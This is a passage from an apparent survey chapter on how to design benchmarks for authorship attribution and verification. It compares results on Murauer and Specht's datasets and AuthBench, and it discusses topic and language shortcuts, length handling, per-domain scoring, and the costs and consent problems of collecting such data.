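The most tightly controlled datasets have the fewest people. In the student corpus, every writer covers every topic in every genre, but there are only 21 writers. The shortcuts a model can use also differ between datasets. A model that does well on CrossNews might be recognising newspapers, which would not help it on AVShift, so good results on both are better evidence than a good result on one.

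### Why one dataset is not enough

Even a well-controlled dataset supports conclusions only about its own authors and texts. Murauer and Specht (2021) made this argument in *Developing a Benchmark for Reducing Data Bias in Authorship Attribution* and tested it by running eight models on seven datasets. Their example is a 2007 study that compared 39 kinds of feature on a single corpus. Later researchers often cite such findings in work on completely different texts.

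The table shows F1, averaged over authors, for three of the eight models. In the last two rows, where the training and test languages differ, the part-of-speech trigrams use grammatical labels that work in many languages.

| Test | Character trigrams | Part-of-speech trigrams | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.979 |
| Financial news | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.659 |
| Student corpus, new topics | 0.614 | 0.544 | 0.604 |
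| Student corpus, new genres | 0.685 | 0.452 | 0.289 |
| *Guardian*, new topics | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| *Guardian*, new genres | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.450 |
| PAN 2018 fan fiction, five languages | 0.493 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| Novels, new language | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.157 |
| Reddit, new language | 0.049 | 0.131 | 0.268 |

Each of the three models scores highest in at least two rows. Character trigrams score 0.970 on film reviews and 0.049 on Reddit users who switch language, where guessing would score about 0.04. The number of candidates also changes between rows, from six novelists to 62 film reviewers, so a drop in score does not measure the effect of domain alone. On the novels, none of the three models does much better than guessing.

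A study that uses only one dataset can also reach a general conclusion that another dataset might not support. Murauer and Specht conclude that new genres are usually harder than new topics and name character trigrams on the student corpus as the only exception. Their results include two more exceptions on that corpus, both from a method that learns a vector for each document. On the *Guardian* articles, all eight models did worse on new genres than on new topics.

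The code that Murauer and Specht published is also called authbench, but it is a separate project from the Cornell benchmark.

### Whether breadth is enough

One remedy for a narrow dataset is to collect many kinds of text in one place. *AuthBench* contains 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. They come from 17 sources, including YouTube comments, news headlines, blogs, Arabic poetry and old books. The researchers sorted the texts into 66 genres within nine broad groups.

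They tested 47 neural models without training them on authorship, along with three simpler baselines. None of the neural models has more than eight billion parameters, and they did not include author embeddings such as LUAR, so the results do not show the best that current methods could do. In the retrieval test, each model searches a pool of 21,808 texts for one by the same author as the query. The table shows four of the models.

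| Model | Success@5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, an embedding made for text search | 0.258 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 0.247 | 0.968 |
| Character n-grams | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| BERT, English version | 0.145 | 0.944 |

The best retrieval model returns a correct text in its top five results for only about a quarter of queries, while the best verifier, Llama 3.1, has an AUC close to 1. These results are compatible, because Llama 3.1 does nearly as well at retrieval as the leading model.

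An AUC of 0.968 means that a wrong text scores higher than a right one 3.2% of the time. In a pool of 21,808 texts, that puts about 700 wrong texts above the right one on average. Retrieval succeeds only if at most four wrong texts, or 0.02% of the pool, score higher than the right one. With only 100 candidates, the same AUC would put about three wrong texts above the right one on average, so retrieval would look much easier.

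The figure of 700 is approximate, because *AuthBench* calculates AUC from all the queries together and scores may be higher for one query than for another. It also averages very different cases. Llama 3.1 succeeds on about a quarter of the queries, so for the rest the right text must often be much further down the list.

Llama 3.1 has an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at one cut-off it rejects 7.6% of true matches and accepts 7.6% of wrong texts. An investigator who used that cut-off to search the whole pool would find 92.4% of the true matches but also accept about 1,660 wrong texts per query. A verifier that works well for comparing two essays may therefore be useless for searching a website.

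### Easy pairs and broad labels

The AUC of 0.968 is also less impressive than it looks, because most different-author pairs are easy to tell apart. By default, every text in the pool that is not by the query's author counts as a different-author example. Judging by the shares of the ten languages in the whole collection, the two texts are in different languages in about 87% of these pairs. If each author writes in only one language, a program that recognised languages perfectly and ignored everything else would have an AUC of about 0.93.

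A model could reach an overall AUC of 0.968 by separating the languages perfectly, even if its AUC on pairs in the same language were only 0.76. The overall figure does not show whether any model does this, but the results for Hindi suggest that language matters a great deal. GTE, an embedding model made for English, has an equal error rate of 4.0% on Hindi and 21.6% on English. On Hindi it beats Llama 3.1, which has a rate of 4.5%, but it is unlikely to be better at capturing the style of Hindi writers. Only 1.6% of the texts are in Hindi, so a model that can distinguish the Hindi script from other scripts can reject nearly every wrong text.

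The genre labels are also limited, because the researchers created each author's identifier from the username and the name of the source, so someone who posts on YouTube and also writes a blog counts as two people. Some sources contain several genres, but no same-author pair can span two sources. The 66 genres therefore show how well models recognise bloggers and poets among other texts, but provide little evidence on whether a model can match a blogger's posts to the same person's poems.

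Comparisons between the genres are also hard to interpret. The highest Success@5 is 0.838 for research papers, 0.538 for literature and 0.236 for social media. Several things other than style could contribute to these differences:

- Research papers make up 0.4% of the collection and social media posts 41%. A model that recognises the genre has far fewer research papers to search.
- Scientists often write several papers on one subject. The label gives only the first author, although other people may have written much of the text.
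- The researchers split long works into shorter texts, so two texts by a novelist may be passages from the same book, with the same characters.
- Some of the "authors" in the news section are publishers. Matching two headlines from one publisher may mean recognising its house style or its usual subjects.

Some groups are small despite the size of the collection. All the published scores for film, book and music reviews are multiples of 1/57, which implies there were only 57 queries. The best score, 0.088, would then be five right answers. By the same reasoning, the scores for poetry come from only 36 queries.

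*AuthBench* acknowledges that language, genre and length are correlated in its data and that some differences may come from the sources. It is useful for finding models that fail in a particular language or on a particular kind of text. But covering many languages and kinds of text does not by itself separate an author's style from the place where the author writes.

### How a test treats long texts

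Two research teams can use the same texts and still rank models differently if they handle long texts differently. Many networks can process only a limited amount of text at once, often 512 tokens. A tester can cut off the rest, or divide the text into pieces and average their vectors. Rivera Soto and colleagues tried both methods in their benchmark of style embeddings, using verification pairs in Dutch, Greek and Spanish from PAN's 2013–2015 tasks.

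The first two columns of the table show the resulting AUC. The other two come from a separate test on passages from PAN's style-change tasks, where topic helps on the easy pairs but not on the hard ones. StyleDistance was trained on examples that differ in style but not in meaning, and mStyleDistance is its multilingual version.

| Model | Whole text, in pieces | Text cut short | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
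|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 0.724 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| Conversation-trained network of Wegmann and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.603 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| LUAR | 0.695 | 0.585 | 0.868 | 0.611 |
| MSR, the multilingual network of Kim and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.675 | 0.889 | 0.560 |
| mStyleDistance | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.605 | 0.505 |

Cutting the texts to each model's input limit moves MSR from fourth place to first and StyleDistance from first to fourth, even though the texts, authors and models are the same in both columns. Because the limits differ, the shortened test may partly favour models with higher limits. Averaging over pieces of each text lets every model use the whole text, which makes the comparison fairer.

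The models' ranking also changes when topic is no longer a useful clue. MSR ranks first of these five models on the easy pairs but fourth on the hard ones, where the conversation-trained network leads. A benchmark therefore has to specify how to prepare the texts and how its pairs were chosen, because either can change which model ranks first.

### The same authors and carefully chosen pairs

A test of whether style carries over from one domain to another needs the same authors in several domains. If the essays come from one group of people and the emails from another, a difference in scores may reflect the people rather than the domain. The dataset should also include pairs of texts from the same domain. With essays, emails and forum posts by the same people, there are three kinds of pair within a domain and three across domains. The within-domain scores show how easy these people are to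 tell apart when the domain stays the same. PAN's 2022 and 2023 tests lacked within-domain pairs, so their poor results are hard to explain.

A diverse test dataset needs *hard negatives*, which are pairs of texts by different people on similar topics, so that a verifier can't succeed just by detecting a difference in topic. Posts by different people in the same conversation are one source. Wang describes a similar effect in transcribed speech, where models trained on written text did markedly worse as researchers controlled the topic of conversation more tightly.

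A test made only of hard pairs creates the opposite shortcut, however, because a program can answer "different authors" whenever the topics match. A safer design uses equal numbers of four kinds of pair:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | 2,500 pairs | 2,500 pairs |
| Different authors | 2,500 pairs | 2,500 pairs |

In this design, a verifier that looks only at topic is right half the time, whichever rule it follows. If the tester reports a separate score for each of the four cells, readers can also see dependence on topic, because a verifier that follows topic does well in two cells and badly in the other two. The topics need to be checked as well as labelled, because fandoms with different names can share characters. HITS tries to reduce this problem.

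Test authors should also be absent from the training data, at least for verification and retrieval. Otherwise a network can learn to recognise particular authors, and its score will overstate how well it handles new ones. *AuthBench* does not separate its training and test authors. This matters little for networks that were not trained on it, but it will matter once developers use its training set. In closed-set attribution, the training and test authors have to be the same, so the texts should be separated instead, with all passages from one essay kept on the same side of the split.

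Keeping training and test data separate becomes harder as researchers reuse one another's datasets. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that StyleDistance had been trained on two of the eleven datasets in their test of whether embeddings favour style over content. Its lead over the conversation-trained network fell from about 12 points to about 2 when those two datasets were excluded. With frontier models, it may be impossible to keep the data separate, since companies rarely publish which texts they trained on. Testers can at least report results for familiar and unfamiliar authors separately.

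### Baselines that ignore style

Every test dataset should come with the score of a *topic-only baseline*. On PAN's fan fiction, the model given only content words had an AUC of 0.95, which makes a verifier's score of 0.96 less impressive. The baseline does not measure exactly how much topic contributes, but if a new method does no better, its score is poor evidence that it has learned anything besides topic.

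Most of the other shortcuts in the comparison table are as easy to check as topic. A tester can write a program that answers "same author" when two texts share a language, website, newspaper or approximate date. The program needs no training and runs in minutes. On *AuthBench*, it would show how much of the AUC a system could get from language alone, and on CrossNews it would show the same for newspapers.

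Simple methods such as character n-grams are also useful for comparison, but they do not replace these baselines because they use both style and topic. A network that beats them may be better at using either one.

### Length, language and period

Longer texts contain more evidence, so a genre with longer texts will look easier unless the tester *equalises text length*. In *AuthBench*, one version of Llama 3.1 has a Success@5 of 0.135 on texts of up to ten tokens and 0.543 on texts of more than 500. Wang cites an experiment in which two verifiers' c@1 scores fell from 0.970 and 0.923 on full texts to 0.727 and 0.505 when the researchers cut the texts to 250 characters without changing the domain.

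The total amount of text per author also matters. Researchers once reported a 23-fold difference between Shakespeare and Marlowe in the number of function-word pairs that only one of them used. According to Wang, Barber compared equal amounts of text by the two playwrights in 2020, and the difference disappeared.

Equal lengths make a test less realistic. Rivera Soto and colleagues kept the natural lengths in their benchmark because blog posts are longer than Reddit comments. Cutting a long text short does not turn it into a natural short one. Sentence lengths vary much less in tweets than in ordinary web prose, for example, so the first 30 words of an article are a poor substitute for a tweet. The best solution is to publish two versions, as AVShift does. The natural-length version shows how well a method would work in practice, and the equal-length version shows how much of the difference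 between genres remains.

A dataset should also cover *several languages*. No model in *AuthBench* is best in all ten languages, and plain character n-grams narrowly come first in Arabic. The best Success@5 is 0.425 in Chinese and 0.190 in Russian. Part of this gap may come from the sources, but Wang also cites a study that found higher scores in English than in Greek under nearly identical conditions. Murauer and Specht found that models matching one person's texts across languages generally did better when trained on another language and tested on English than the other way round.

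Finally, the texts should come from *several periods*, with known dates, because scores fall as the time between two texts increases. People's styles also change at different rates. Wang describes a model trained on 22 American authors that could date a text to within about four to six years, but only if it was written by one of those authors or a close contemporary. A new dataset should include writing by the same people from before and after AI writing tools became common, and record who used them. None of the human-authorship datasets in the comparison table compares these two periods.

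### Scores for each domain

A high overall accuracy can hide cross-genre performance that is close to chance. Suppose a test has 9,000 pairs of texts within a genre and 1,000 pairs across genres, and in half of each group both texts are by the same author. Verifier A is right on 90% of the within-genre pairs and 55% of the cross-genre pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Its overall accuracy is 86.5% (8,100 plus 550 correct answers out of 10,000). Verifier B is slightly less accurate within a genre and much more accurate across genres.

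| Pairs | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 within a genre | 90% | 86% |
| 1,000 across genres | 55% | 80% |
| All 10,000 | 86.5% | 85.4% |
| Average of the two accuracies | 72.5% | 83% |

A leaderboard that ranks by overall accuracy puts A first, although A can hardly match authors across genres. Giving same-genre and cross-genre pairs equal weight reverses the order, but that average is also incomplete, since A is still the better choice for someone who only compares emails with emails.

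The same thing happens with real models. Murauer and Specht grouped their results by the kind of change. Character trigrams and RoBERTa both average 0.70 on new topics. On new genres, the trigrams score 0.65 and RoBERTa 0.33, but on new languages the trigrams score 0.07 and RoBERTa 0.25. These differences can't be seen in the overall averages, which are 0.56 for the trigrams and 0.49 for RoBERTa.

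Separate scores are useful only if each one comes from enough authors. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of 10,000 pairs. If every pair involved different authors, the margin of error (at the 95% confidence level) would be less than one percentage point. If the pairs came from only 100 authors, and the verifier got either all or none of a given author's pairs right, the margin would be about eight percentage points. Real tests fall between these extremes. A dataset should therefore report the number of authors as well as the number of pairs for each score.

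### What such a dataset would cost

Meeting all these requirements in one dataset would take a lot of writing. Suppose each person writes four texts for every combination of three genres, three topics and two periods. That makes 72 texts per person, or 36,000 words if each text has 500. Each student in the CMCC corpus produced about 22,000 words. With 200 people, the dataset would contain 7.2 million words. The two periods would also have to be years apart, and some people would drop out.

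Researchers can save most of this effort by running several smaller tests that each change one thing. One group of people might write about one subject in two genres, while another writes about two subjects in one genre. These tests show the effect of each change separately, but not how the changes combine, and outside the laboratory they usually occur together. Wang likewise recommends several designs for different questions: the same authors across genres, different authors in one conversation, and parallel texts that say the same thing in different styles.

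Collecting texts that people have already written is cheaper but requires *account linking*, which means establishing that accounts on different websites belong to the same person. Journalists who use their real names are easy to link, but they are unusual writers, and even the automatic part of CrossNews has some wrong matches. People may also have good reasons to keep their accounts separate. A dataset that connected a person's work emails to their anonymous forum account would cause the same harm that many people fear from authorship models.

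*Consent* is difficult to obtain at this scale. *AuthBench* relied on the terms of the websites and existing datasets and did not contact the writers. It replaced usernames with codes, but this gives only partial protection, because a search engine can often find the original of a public comment and frontier models can sometimes name an author from the text alone. For ten of the 17 sources, *AuthBench* treats redistribution as legally uncertain or restricted and provides a way to rebuild the data instead of the text itself. If users later delete their comments, other researchers can no longer rebuild the same test.

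Recruited writers can give proper consent and write in whatever genres a study needs. However, the samples are small, as in HIATUS, and the texts may differ from what people write for their own purposes.

### Whether a test need only match its use

A developer might object that most of this breadth is unnecessary. A school that compares pupils' essays with their earlier essays does not need to know how its verifier handles Hindi stories or YouTube comments. In forensics, Grant similarly argues in a 2022 work listed by Wang that validation applies to a protocol for a particular case question, not to a system in general. Murauer and Specht also accept that not every model has to work on every kind of text, and they propose subsets of their benchmark for particular applications, such as several datasets of social media posts for a model meant only for social media.

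The objection is right that an average over ten languages is a poor guide to performance on English school essays, and that a few hundred essays from similar schools would be much more useful. A developer who tests only on those essays must limit any claims to school essays.

It is much less convincing as an argument against hard pairs and the other controls, because real use often requires them. Pupils in a class usually write about the same book, while each pupil's earlier essays are usually about other books. A verifier that matches topics therefore fails on the school's ordinary cases. If the developer tests it on random essays from many schools, it may score well and then wrongly flag honest pupils. The note in the office kitchen presents a similar problem, since all five colleagues who might have written it know about the fridge.

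The writing that a method is used on also changes after the test. A banned forum user may avoid their old subjects to escape detection, and pupils may start polishing their essays with AI. A test that matched a school's essays in 2021 may not match its essays in 2026, so the school would need to repeat the test with recent ones.
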